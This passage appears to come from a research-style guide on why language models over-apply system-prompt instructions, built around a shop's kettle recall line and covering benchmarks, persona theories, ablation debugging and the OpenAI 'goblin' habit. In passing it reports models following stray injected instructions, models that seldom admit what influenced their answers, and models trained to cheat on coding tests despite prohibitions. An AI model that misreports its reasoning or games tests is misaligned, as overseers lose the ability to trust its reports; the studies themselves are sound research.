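In the Qwen3 family, with reasoning turned off, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). The decline appeared in all three arrangements. Turning reasoning on worsened results for ordinary models of up to about 32 billion parameters but improved them for three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this design from that of size.

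To explain the decline, the researchers measured how surprising good and bad replies were to each model. For the smallest model, the bad replies were 2.24 times as surprising as the good ones, but for the 32-billion-parameter model the ratio was only 1.30. The researchers conclude that larger models increasingly treat stray remarks as plausible instructions. However, all the bad replies came from the largest Qwen3 model, so they may have been less surprising to larger models in the same family partly because those models write in a similar way.

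On this evidence, a smaller model would be a poor choice for a shop. The best proprietary models generally did better than the others, although none resisted every distraction. Training can also reduce the weakness. After Su and colleagues rewarded the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for meeting the five criteria, its pass rate with the task in the system prompt rose from 60% to 75.5%, and its scores on general tests of instruction-following didn't fall.

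In DistractionIF, the stray instructions are in the text that the model has to process, even when the task itself is in the system prompt, and the model should never follow them. The K2 line, by contrast, is a real instruction from the operator that the assistant should follow for some customers. A model could learn to ignore every instruction inside a document and still read the recall notice to everyone. A general readiness to treat text as something to act on might carry over to over-application, but DistractionIF doesn't test that in a system prompt.

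### The nearest test of both errors

No study turned up that measures how often models apply a system prompt rule about one subject both to that subject and to others, though one may exist. The related problem of models misapplying stored facts about a user has also had little direct testing. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) identifies only two benchmarks, one of them PersistBench, that directly test whether facts from one area of a user's life leak into another.

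The closest match is a test of reminders in *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi. Many messages later the user writes, "I've arrived", and the model should remind them about the cello. In a matching version, something in between has removed the risk of leaving the cello behind, so the model should not mention it. A third version adds another request to the final message. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model gave a reminder.

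| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | Reminder not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92.8 | 64.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 56.1 |

The models that most often gave reminders when they should have also gave more unnecessary ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more proactive models may have defaulted to always reminding the user. The first and last columns imply that GPT-5.2 without reasoning was no better than GPT-4o at telling when a reminder was needed (d′ of about 1.1 against 1.3), but was much more inclined to give one. High reasoning raised its d′ to about 1.9, almost entirely through extra correct reminders. These values are rough because the unnecessary reminders come from only three of the benchmark's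 five categories.

An operator who keeps the same prompt but switches from GPT-4o to a model like GPT-5.2 might therefore see more K2 owners get the warning, but also more leaks. The leak rate for questions about Sunday should be much lower than 56%, though, because the TriggerBench conversations that need no reminder still contain the original risk, and the model has to notice that something has removed it. The equivalent in the shop would be a customer who has already returned her K2 and asks how to use its replacement. In TriggerBench, the facts that call for a reminder also come from the user, whereas in the shop they come from the operator.

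Models seem to connect a message to an earlier one more easily when the two share words. In one category, users state a rule and later propose something that breaks it, usually in some of the same words. GPT-4.1 caught 96% of these cases, compared with 57% in a category where the two messages almost never had a content word in common. Zhang and colleagues think the repeated words serve as a cue. The same cue could mislead an assistant when a customer mentions a kettle that isn't a K2, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

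The most relevant result for the K2 line comes from a test of explicit requests. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same conversations, but added a sentence in which the user asks for a warning if they forget. In the category with few shared words, correct reminders rose from 57.4% to 100%, but unnecessary ones also rose, from 17.6% to 26.8%. In the category where users state rules, correct reminders rose from 96.2% to 99.2% and unnecessary ones stayed at 21.8%. "Tell customers to stop using it" is also an explicit request. It probably makes the assistant warn K2 owners more reliably than a bare statement that the kettle has been recalled, but it may also produce more warnings for people who have already sent theirs back.

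## What a model infers from a single directive

In Zhang and colleagues' test, explicit requests led GPT-4.1 to give more reminders, perhaps because a request also shows what matters to the person making it. The K2 line instructs the assistant to warn customers, but it is also evidence that someone at the shop thought the recall was worth writing down, and perhaps of what kind of assistant the shop wants. If the model infers things from that evidence, a leak could result from a guess about the shop's wishes. This would differ from semantic leakage, which needs only the associations of the words.

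Two accounts could explain such a guess. On the conversational account, the model takes the mention of a subject as a sign that the subject matters now. On the persona account, an instruction suggests a character, and the model also adopts that character's other habits. No direct test of either account was found that used a system prompt line about one subject. The evidence comes from experiments on people, on stored facts about users and on personality traits.

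### The conversational account

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation cooperate by following maxims, one of which is to be relevant. Sperber and Wilson later built a theory around relevance. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes the theory as holding that listeners presume a remark is worth the effort of processing and is the most relevant one the speaker could offer, given the speaker's abilities and priorities.

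Applied to the kettle, the argument goes like this:

1. Speakers mention only what matters to the conversation they are in.
2. Listeners count on this, so they treat the mention of a subject as evidence that it matters.
3. A language model does the same, having learned from text that people wrote for one another.
4. The system prompt reaches the model as a remark by the shop at the start of this conversation.
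5. The shop mentioned the recall, so the recall matters here, even though the customer asked about Sunday.

The argument is strongest when the K2 notice is the only product notice in the system prompt, because its presence is then harder to explain unless the kettle is relevant to the conversation. The notice suggests little about the current customer when it appears among forty others.

People do seem to reason like this. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, asked 44 German students how likely it was that a certain man was an engineer. The students knew that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They also read a description that the researchers considered nearly useless for guessing his profession: he had four children, took no interest in politics, and liked sailing and mathematical puzzles. Students who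 thought a psychologist had written the description put the probability at 76% on average. Those who thought a computer had drawn the same sentences at random from psychologists' files put it at 40%, much closer to the 30% implied by the group's make-up. The researchers' explanation is that readers can expect sentences to be relevant when they come from a person, but not when they are drawn at random.

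However, each of those averages comes from only 11 students. The pattern also reversed when the instructions presented the task as a problem for statisticians, with averages of 55% for a researcher's description and 74% for the computer's. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that random samples carry authority in statistics, but they had made no clear prediction for this version.

Their second experiment may be more relevant to system prompts. Some students judged two people from the same group, and others judged one person as a member of two groups with different proportions of engineers. The first set relied more on the descriptions, with an average estimate of 73% against 51%. People apparently treat what varies as the point of the exercise and what stays constant as background. A shop worker who sees the same recall notice by the till all day learns to treat it as background. The model can't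 learn this because it carries nothing over from one customer to the next.

On this view, the operator shares the blame. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that experimenters routinely present irrelevant information as if it were relevant, which makes people look worse at judging than they are. A shop that puts the K2 line into every conversation similarly implies that the line is always relevant, which makes its assistant look worse at judging than it is.

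### Do models draw such inferences?

The third premise, that models respond to a mention as people do, is the weak one. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a related inference in *Hey, guess what*. In one dialogue, a speaker tells a friend that Anahita thanked her boss, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Most people mean their thanks, so the remark is pointless unless Anahita usually doesn't. Human readers tended to draw that conclusion from remarks of this kind, but only with the emphasis. When the speaker mentioned the same sort of fact plainly, readers tended to rate it as more usual for the person than if nobody had mentioned it. They also rated unusual events, such as Anahita being in tears, as more usual when the speaker mentioned them, with or without the emphasis.

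Chi and colleagues tested 28 combinations of language model and questioning method. Only six reliably produced both kinds of inference, and four of those used larger models that reasoned step by step. Many of the others disagreed with people about which events were typical, so they had little basis for noticing an odd remark. If most models miss the oddity of "she meant it", they probably don't routinely work out why a shop mentioned a kettle.

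A defender of the account can reply that the exceptions are large reasoning models, which an operator may well be using. The kettle example also requires a simpler inference, since the model only has to take a mention as a sign of importance, not notice that a remark is pointless. But judging how often Anahita cries is fairly different from judging what a shop wants, so this reply leaves the account possible but gives it little support.

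A model also has to notice what the user leaves out. A customer who asks only about Sunday has given the assistant a reason to think that kettles don't matter to her. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise when a stored user preference is irrelevant. Given one preference and one query, the model had to choose whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and a small Qwen model 6%, although the prompt told all of them to judge whether the preference applied.

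Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to a tendency to reuse words already in the input, which Niu and colleagues called contextual entrainment. When a user asked for a present for a cat, words such as "reunion" and "lively" from an irrelevant preference became more probable in the answer. If that is the whole cause, the failure doesn't involve guessing at anyone's intentions. But the word-level analysis covers answers that models write, while the percentages above come from multiple-choice questions, so word reuse may not explain those errors.

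Their remedy offers some support for the conversational account. The model considers how the user would have worded the query if they had wanted the preference to apply, and compares that with the actual query. It also weighs how plausible each intention is, given what it knows about the user. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 83%. A plain reminder to check whether preferences applied cut the share to 24%. Perhaps mentioning the preferences again made them seem more important, though it may simply have drawn attention to them.

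So reasoning about what people mean can prevent over-application as well as cause it. The model could infer from the shop's mention of the kettle that it should bring the kettle up, or from the customer's silence about it that it shouldn't. In the most plausible version of the conversational account, the model gives too much weight to the mention and too little to the silence.

### The persona account

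Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, treat a chatbot as something like a character in a story that the language model writes. Extended to a line in a system prompt, the persona selection model gives this argument:

1. By learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many characters: real people, fictional ones and AI systems.
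2. Further training favours some versions of one character, the Assistant, without reducing it to a single fixed personality.
3. Text supplied during use, including the system prompt, narrows the range of versions further.
4. Traits come in bundles, because someone who has one trait is more likely to have certain others.
5. An instruction that suits a particular kind of character therefore makes that character's other habits more likely too.

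Marks and colleagues apply the point about bundles mainly to training, where a narrow habit can spread widely, but they also cite evidence that prompts work in a similar way. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data can all strengthen or weaken these same patterns.

In the shop example, the account would suggest that someone who keeps warning people about a kettle is a worrier. A worrier who helps a customer choose a wedding present will dwell on overheating and safety certificates. The account therefore offers another explanation of slant, and could also explain open mentions.

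The account is much worse at explaining why a model would answer a question about Sunday opening hours with only the recall notice. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do, and a competent shop assistant would give the hours. Even an anxious one would probably give them before mentioning the kettle. Taken literally, then, the account predicts that the notice should rarely replace the answer.

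Marks and colleagues suggest that when a model behaves as no sensible character would, it may be portraying its character badly, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions. In their example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then, in the same answer, that it was correct. A prompt that calls for both a helpful assistant and a recall notice might produce similarly inconsistent answers. This explanation is possible, but it makes the account difficult to test on leaks, because it attributes sensible answers to the character and strange ones to poor acting. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains.

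### Raising one trait and measuring the others

The claim that traits occur together is easier to test. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover, which is a change in one behaviour caused by instructing or training a model to show a different one. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism, risk-taking and caring about the user. They raised one trait at a time and then scored the model on all 24.

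The experiments used four methods to raise a trait: a system prompt that asked for it, eight example answers in the prompt that showed it, fine-tuning on 50 such answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for showing it. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its version without instruction training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only the two instruction-trained models received system prompts.

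Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A→B) = L_B(after raising A) − L_B(before)

where L_B is the average, over the test questions for B, of

ln[q / (1 − q)] / σ_B, with q = (score + 0.5) / 101

The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, where scores have little room left to move. A rise from 90 to 99 counts for 2.04, almost as much as the 2.15 for a rise from 50 to 90. Dividing these values by σ_B, the usual spread of scores on that trait, then puts all the traits in comparable units.

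Hunter and colleagues excluded runs in which the intended trait barely moved, leaving 237. For each of these, they divided the average size of the shift in the other traits, upward or downward, by the shift in the intended trait. The median ratio was 0.27 overall and between 0.20 and 0.31 for each of the four methods, including system prompts, which account for 46 of the runs. Runs that moved the intended trait further also tended to move the others further.

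The 27% figure is not the share of unrelated answers that change, and it can't be converted directly into a false alarm rate, because the test questions gave each trait a chance to show and the scoring discarded answers that revealed nothing about it. Some of the shift also comes from something other than the trait that the researchers raised. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on answers that expressed no particular trait moved its scores about half as much as typical spillover did. That control covered only fine-tuning, so how much the mere presence of a system prompt would move the scores is unknown. Each combination of trait, method and model also had only one run, and averaging the absolute sizes of the shifts counts random variation as spillover.

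The pattern of shifts gives the persona account some support. Across all the methods, 19 of the traits fell into three clusters that were much the same in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. Two of the clusters resemble recognisable characters: one joined agreeableness to caring about users and animals, and the other joined narcissism to power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. But fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them care less about users and comply more with harmful requests, which one would not expect of a cooperative person.

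### How predictable spillover is

To use the persona account, an operator would need to predict which traits a line will bring along. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting this spillover. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the forecast ranked the shifts perfectly and 0 means it was no help.

| Basis of the forecast | Spillover it forecasts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
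| The same system prompts on the other model | system prompts | 0.83 |
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | fine-tuning | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | fine-tuning | 0.58 |
| Average shift when other traits were raised | fine-tuning | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fine-tuning | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | fine-tuning | 0.24 |

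Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions, the scoring rules and the system prompts, but not the results. Its forecasts got the direction of the shift right 64% of the time, compared with 60% when the models forecast their own changes. None of Claude's reasoning worked as well as assuming that each trait would shift as it had when the researchers raised other traits.

In one condition, Hunter and colleagues told Claude to base its forecasts on the persona selection model. None of the theories they supplied clearly improved on the forecasts Claude made without one. They conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive", partly because it doesn't explain why the method used to raise a trait affects what else changes.

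Claude's forecasts were only about fine-tuning, so they can't show how hard it is to foresee the effects of a system prompt. The 0.83 figure is more encouraging because it means the same prompts had similar side effects on two quite different models. But it covers only one pair of models, and somebody still has to run the prompts on one of them to learn the side effects.

The larger gap is that Hunter and colleagues used system prompts to request a trait such as narcissism, while the K2 line is an instruction to warn about a kettle. Their results make it plausible that a line describing a character will affect more than the trait it names, but they don't show that a line about a product describes a character.

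### An errand or a character

Suppose the shop is choosing between two lines:

- "Mention the recall when asked about kettles."
- "You care deeply about kettle safety."

The line about mentioning the recall specifies when the recall matters, so the model doesn't have to guess from the fact that the shop brought it up. Any assistant might be given that task, so the line hardly suggests a character. The line about caring deeply has no condition, and it describes a kind of person. Someone who cares deeply about kettle safety might raise it with a customer who is buying a toaster, furnishing a student flat or making a kitchen safe for a toddler. Both accounts therefore predict more leaks from this line, both in open mentions and in slant.

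This is a prediction. Hunter and colleagues didn't compare instructions worded as rules with instructions worded as descriptions of a character, and no other test of the contrast turned up. The two lines also differ in two ways at once, because only one of them has a scope clause. A fair test would need four:

| | No condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Errand | Mention the recall. | Mention the recall when asked about kettles. |
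| Character | You care deeply about kettle safety. | When asked about kettles, you care deeply about kettle safety. |

The last one reads oddly because people don't care about things only when asked, which is the persona account's point. If the character lines affect unrelated conversations more than the errand lines do, even when both have a condition, that supports the persona account. If only the condition makes a difference, the result can be explained without a character. That still wouldn't prove the conversational account, because a model can follow a written condition without inferring anyone's motives.

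Schwarz and colleagues' experiment suggests a more specific test of the conversational account. The shop could keep the K2 line the same and vary a sentence about its source, saying either that the manager wrote the notice for this conversation or that a program adds it to every conversation. The conversational account predicts fewer leaks when a program adds the notice, because nobody chose to include it for this particular conversation. The persona account gives no obvious reason to expect a difference. The shop would also have to check the hit rate.

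## Tracing a leak to its cause

Suppose the shop finds in its logs that the recall notice appears in answers about opening hours. Deleting the two sentences about the K2 would stop this, but then nobody with a K2 would hear about the recall. To keep the sentences and stop the leak, the shop has to know the cause. If the sentences lack a condition, the shop can add one, but if the cause is a habit from the model's training, the leak may persist after any rewording.

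Asking the assistant why it mentioned the kettle won't help much. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on, then checked by asking again without that information. Nine of the models acknowledged a user's suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but also 65% of the time when the suggestion had made no difference. Training smaller models to report such influences helped with most kinds of information, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt. The shop will learn more from ablation, the same check Zhou and colleagues used.

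### Saving and reproducing the leak

For each bad answer, the shop should save the exact text that the model received, because software can add to the prompt that somebody wrote. In July 2025, an update to code upstream of Grok added outdated instructions to its input and was live for 16 hours, according to an xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

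The record should include the role markers, the earlier messages, anything the software looked up, and the model's version and settings. Sometimes reading it is enough to find the cause. The K2 notice may appear twice, once in the system prompt and once in a feed of product news. Or the shop's software may have pasted it into the customer's message, where the model takes it for something the customer wrote. Grok's remarks about a "provided analysis" in May 2025 raised a similar suspicion, but outsiders couldn't check it without seeing the input.

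Next, the shop sends the saved text again with the same settings. Reproducing a problem can be hard. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in spring 2026 that affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. The company's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. One problem was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, so finding the cause took over a week.

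A few clean runs prove little here, just as when testing a new line. The shop should also expect a lower leak rate in the reruns than in the log, because it chose these queries for having already produced leaks. The rerun rate is the baseline for later tests.

Small differences take many queries to detect. With 200 queries per version and a leak rate near 20%, a gap of fewer than about 15 leaks could be chance. The shop would need roughly 2,300 queries per version to have a good chance of telling a 2% leak rate from a 1% rate, so it should test the kinds of query that leak most.

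### Changing one thing at a time

From the third step on, the shop changes one thing, resends the queries, and undoes the change before making the next one.

| Step | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the exact text | The notice is in the customer's message, or somewhere else nobody meant to put it | Misplaced text |
| 2. Reproduce the leak | It doesn't recur in a few hundred runs | A rare leak, or a change in the input, settings or model |
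| 3. Delete the line | Leaks continue | Another part of the input, or training |
| | Leaks stop | The line, for a reason still to find |
| 4. Restore the line with a neutral subject | The new subject leaks as often | A missing or failed condition |
| | The new subject rarely leaks | Salience of the original subject |
| 5. Restore the original subject as a bare fact | Only slant remains | Salience |
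| | The assistant still gives warnings and offers refunds | Broad inference about what the shop wants |
| 6. Restore the full line and add a condition | Leaks stop | The missing condition |
| | Leaks continue on near-matches, such as other kettles | A failed condition |
| | Leaks continue on all kinds of query | Salience or broad inference |
| 7. Move the line | The rate depends on its place in the system prompt | Salience |
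| | Leaks stop once the line is out of the customer's message | Misplaced text |
| 8. Try another model | Only the first model leaks | That model's training |
| | Both leak | The text, or a habit the models share |

If leaks continue after the third step, the shop should delete any other copies of the notice and then empty the whole system prompt. If the model still keeps bringing up kettle safety in a new conversation, it probably learned to do so in training. It can't have learned about this shop's recall unless somebody trained it on the shop's chats.

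The neutral version should keep the original's grammar and give the assistant something dull to tell people: "The T9 tray has been renamed. Tell customers to call it the T10 and offer a catalogue."

If the prompt states only the bare fact, "The K2 kettle has been recalled," and the assistant still mentions it to everyone, the wording alone may cause this, or the model may have inferred that the shop wants customers to know. These causes are hard to separate, but it may help to add a line, as suggested earlier, explaining that a program puts the notice into every conversation. If the assistant then mentions the recall less often, that would suggest the model had been making this inference.

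### The kettle, step by step

Suppose the saved text shows the notice once, in the system prompt, where it belongs. The shop runs 200 off-topic queries under each version and counts open mentions of the recall or the tray. To measure slant, a judge compares 300 pairs of answers to open requests, as before. One answer in each pair comes from the version under test and the other from the same model without the line. The shop also checks 100 customers' questions about the K2. The results are invented.

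| Version | Open mentions, of 200 | Judge picks the tested version | K2 customers warned, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 44 | 64% | 96 |
| Line deleted | 0 | 49% | 0 |
| Tray instead of kettle | 38 | 51% | – |
| Bare fact | 5 | 61% | 70 |
| With "If a customer mentions the K2" | 6 | 62% | 95 |
| Original, moved to the middle | 41 | 63% | 94 |
| Original, on another model | 17 | 58% | 93 |

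The open mentions stop when the shop deletes the line, so the line is responsible for them. The tray comes up almost as often as the kettle did, and the difference could be chance, so the assistant isn't reacting to kettles in particular. It also says little about the recall when it isn't told to. Adding the condition removes most of the mentions, and nearly as many K2 customers still get the warning, so the main cause is the missing condition. If most of the six remaining mentions went to customers with other kettles, the assistant is also misjudging whether near-matches meet the condition.

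The slant has a different cause. With 300 pairs, chance would usually keep the judge's choices between 44% and 56%. They are above 56% with the bare fact and with the condition, but not with the tray. This suggests that the words about the recall cause the slant, whether or not an instruction goes with them. A shop that added the condition and counted only mentions of the K2 would think it had solved the problem, but its answers about wedding presents would still dwell on safety certificates.

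Moving the line makes no clear difference. The other model leaks less, so changing models might help, but both models leak and the text is easier to change. Finally, the shop should run the original line again on the original model. If the leaks don't return, something else changed during the test; the supplier may have updated the model.

### What an ablation can miss

The line that causes a leak may not mention the leaked subject, so searching the prompt for that subject can miss it. When xAI ran its ablations in July 2025, it blamed three lines, two of which concerned only style, according to the company statement quoted by Willison. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the other was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that such lines had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

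Removing one line at a time can also overlook lines that act together. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model that had to calculate how long workers would take to complete a puzzle. It answered "1" five times out of five. Removing the requirement to convert the units changed all five answers, four to 60 and one to 30. The 30 apparently came from another instruction, which told the model to report a smaller number than the one it calculated, yet removing only that instruction changed none of the original answers. Similarly, if either of two lines about product safety is enough to cause the leak, removing only one wouldn't stop it, and the shop would have to remove both at once to find out.

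In a long prompt, the shop can save time by removing half of the lines, then half of the suspicious half, and so on. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also estimate how much each paragraph of the prompt contributes to an answer. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this for a 12-paragraph system prompt, and compares each paragraph's contribution with its contribution when the user makes a neutral request. The neutral request may be more useful for finding over-application, since a recall notice that contributes heavily there is probably affecting many unrelated answers.

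An ablation also shows only the effects that its tests measure. One of Anthropic's three changes was a system prompt line limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. The line passed several weeks of tests. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance on two models. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

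### A habit that outlasted its prompt

Deleting a prompt line would not have been enough to stop OpenAI's models from mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using creature metaphors in unrelated conversations.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with language. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Anyone tracing the leak at this point would have suspected the Nerdy prompt, although the part that OpenAI published names no creatures.

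But a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt. After OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy responses.

OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, where one of the scores used to reward answers was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this score tended to favour the answers that contained them. (The figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much the score favoured goblins in any one answer.)

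The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As training continued, though, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from conversations with the prompt to those without it. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but another reward that favoured creatures everywhere could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

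Reusing the model's answers probably spread the habit further. The company describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model produces more such answers.
4. Developers use some of its answers as examples for later fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become habitual, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

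In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread by training small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then trying others. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. But when the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

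The habit spread much more when the model had earlier training on goblins. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under one of three other prompts. Outside the training prompt, it mentioned goblins 68.0% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% without the first round. Much of that came from the first round, which alone produced 46.4%. The experiment supports the idea that goblins in general training data can make a habit spread, though it used example answers rather than rewards. It also suggests that rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt may not have been enough by itself.

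No prompt told the models to mention goblins, so this was not over-application in the strict sense. The case still matters to operators because the answers can look the same as over-application. An operator who ran the third step of the procedure would have seen the leaks continue under an empty system prompt, but an operator can't change a supplier's rewards. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

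### The creature line in Codex

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) posted the wording on 28 April, the day before the company explained it. The instruction tells the model not to talk about goblins, pigeons, four other named creatures, or any "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. It appears twice in the published prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

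This is a topic-specific instruction written to suppress a leak, and its scope clause is unusually strict. A model that over-applied it might avoid recommending "rubber-duck debugging", a common name for finding a fault by explaining the code aloud. The instruction also puts the creatures' names into every Codex conversation, which is one reason such prohibitions can backfire.

OpenAI published no measure of the line's effect. It did publish a command that starts Codex after removing every line of the instructions that contains "goblins", including both copies of this one. Anyone could use the command to measure the effect by comparing Codex's behavior with and without the line.

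Indirect evidence suggests that an instruction may only partly suppress a trained habit. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept every harmful request, and it accepted 26.2% of them when the system prompt told it to refuse. The same kind of model, trained with rewards to cheat on coding problems, cheated in 53.6% of its answers when the system prompt forbade cheating and 41.8% when there was no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Codex line on models trained to mention goblins, but the average they report also covers more than a dozen other prompts.

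Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* describes data from LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models. GPT-5.5 used more creature words there, and the site had no instruction against them. That is evidence that the habit exists without the Codex prompt, but reports from outside OpenAI don't show how the prompt's line against creature words affects the habit either.

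*goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared five GPT models with and without the Codex prompt, using ten answers per condition. In a conversation about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once without the prompt and never with it. The other three models, including GPT-5.5, never mentioned goblins in either condition, so there were no mentions for the creature line to suppress. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The creature line might have caused this change, but so might any other line, because the test added or removed the whole prompt at once.

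## Wording an instruction so that it stays on its subject

If a shop finds that an instruction comes up in unrelated conversations because it lacks a condition, the shop can add one. The instruction currently reads, "The K2 kettle has been recalled. Tell customers to stop using it and offer a refund." Several changes could help keep it on its subject. Experiments on related problems support some of these changes, while others rest on the advice and habits of companies that write prompts for their own models.

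### Saying when the line applies

The most important change is to add a scope clause:

> If a customer mentions the K2 kettle, tell them that the shop has recalled it, that they should stop using it and that they can have a refund.

The old wording left the assistant to work out whom the notice was for, while the new wording gives it a condition it can check against the customer's message. The experimental support for this is indirect and mixed. The models in *ContextAdapt* rarely invoked a written exception when its conditions weren't met, but Gupta and Tanwisuth's explicit conditions didn't make models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

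Putting the condition first may also help. A model processes each word using only the text before it, so it can read "stop using it" as conditional only if the condition came earlier. The order may not matter much, though, because the model can still combine the condition and the instruction when it writes its answer.

The order therefore rests on practice, which varies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for people who build on its Claude models, includes a block of instructions about children's medicines, with five versions for different models. Three open with the condition "This applies only when the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child". Another puts the condition after the first paragraph, and the last repeats it in several instructions. Anthropic doesn't explain the differences, but they suggest that a clause written for one model may need changing for another.

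A condition alone leaves the model to infer what to do when it isn't met, so the shop could add:

> Otherwise, answer the customer's question as usual.

This follows Anthropic's advice to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do, although Anthropic's example is about formatting. One version of the medicine block has a similar clause: "If no child is mentioned, Claude answers as it would for an adult." The instruction also needs a sentence for K2 owners, such as "Then answer anything else they asked", because the recall notice can otherwise replace the answer to their other questions. Both additions are based on practice.

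### Borderline cases and reasons

The shop also has to decide what to do about customers who might own a K2 but haven't said so. If it wants to reach them, it can name the case:

> If a customer asks about using or cleaning a kettle and doesn't name the model, answer the question and add that K2 owners should stop using theirs.

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, parts of which appear in Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, forbids reproducing lyrics and poems but allows a Shakespeare sonnet or a Keats ode. It also rules out lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Anthropic presumably expected the model, or its users, to get these cases wrong.

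Naming borderline cases is another practice that hasn't been tested directly. It also adds rules, and Mu and colleagues found that models followed if-then rules less reliably as the number of rules grew. The shop should probably name only the cases that have gone wrong in its own tests or logs.

Including the reason for an instruction can help the assistant handle cases that nobody listed. Anthropic suggests replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. If the K2 notice states that the lid can come loose, the assistant can give a sensible answer to an owner who wants to keep hers for watering plants.

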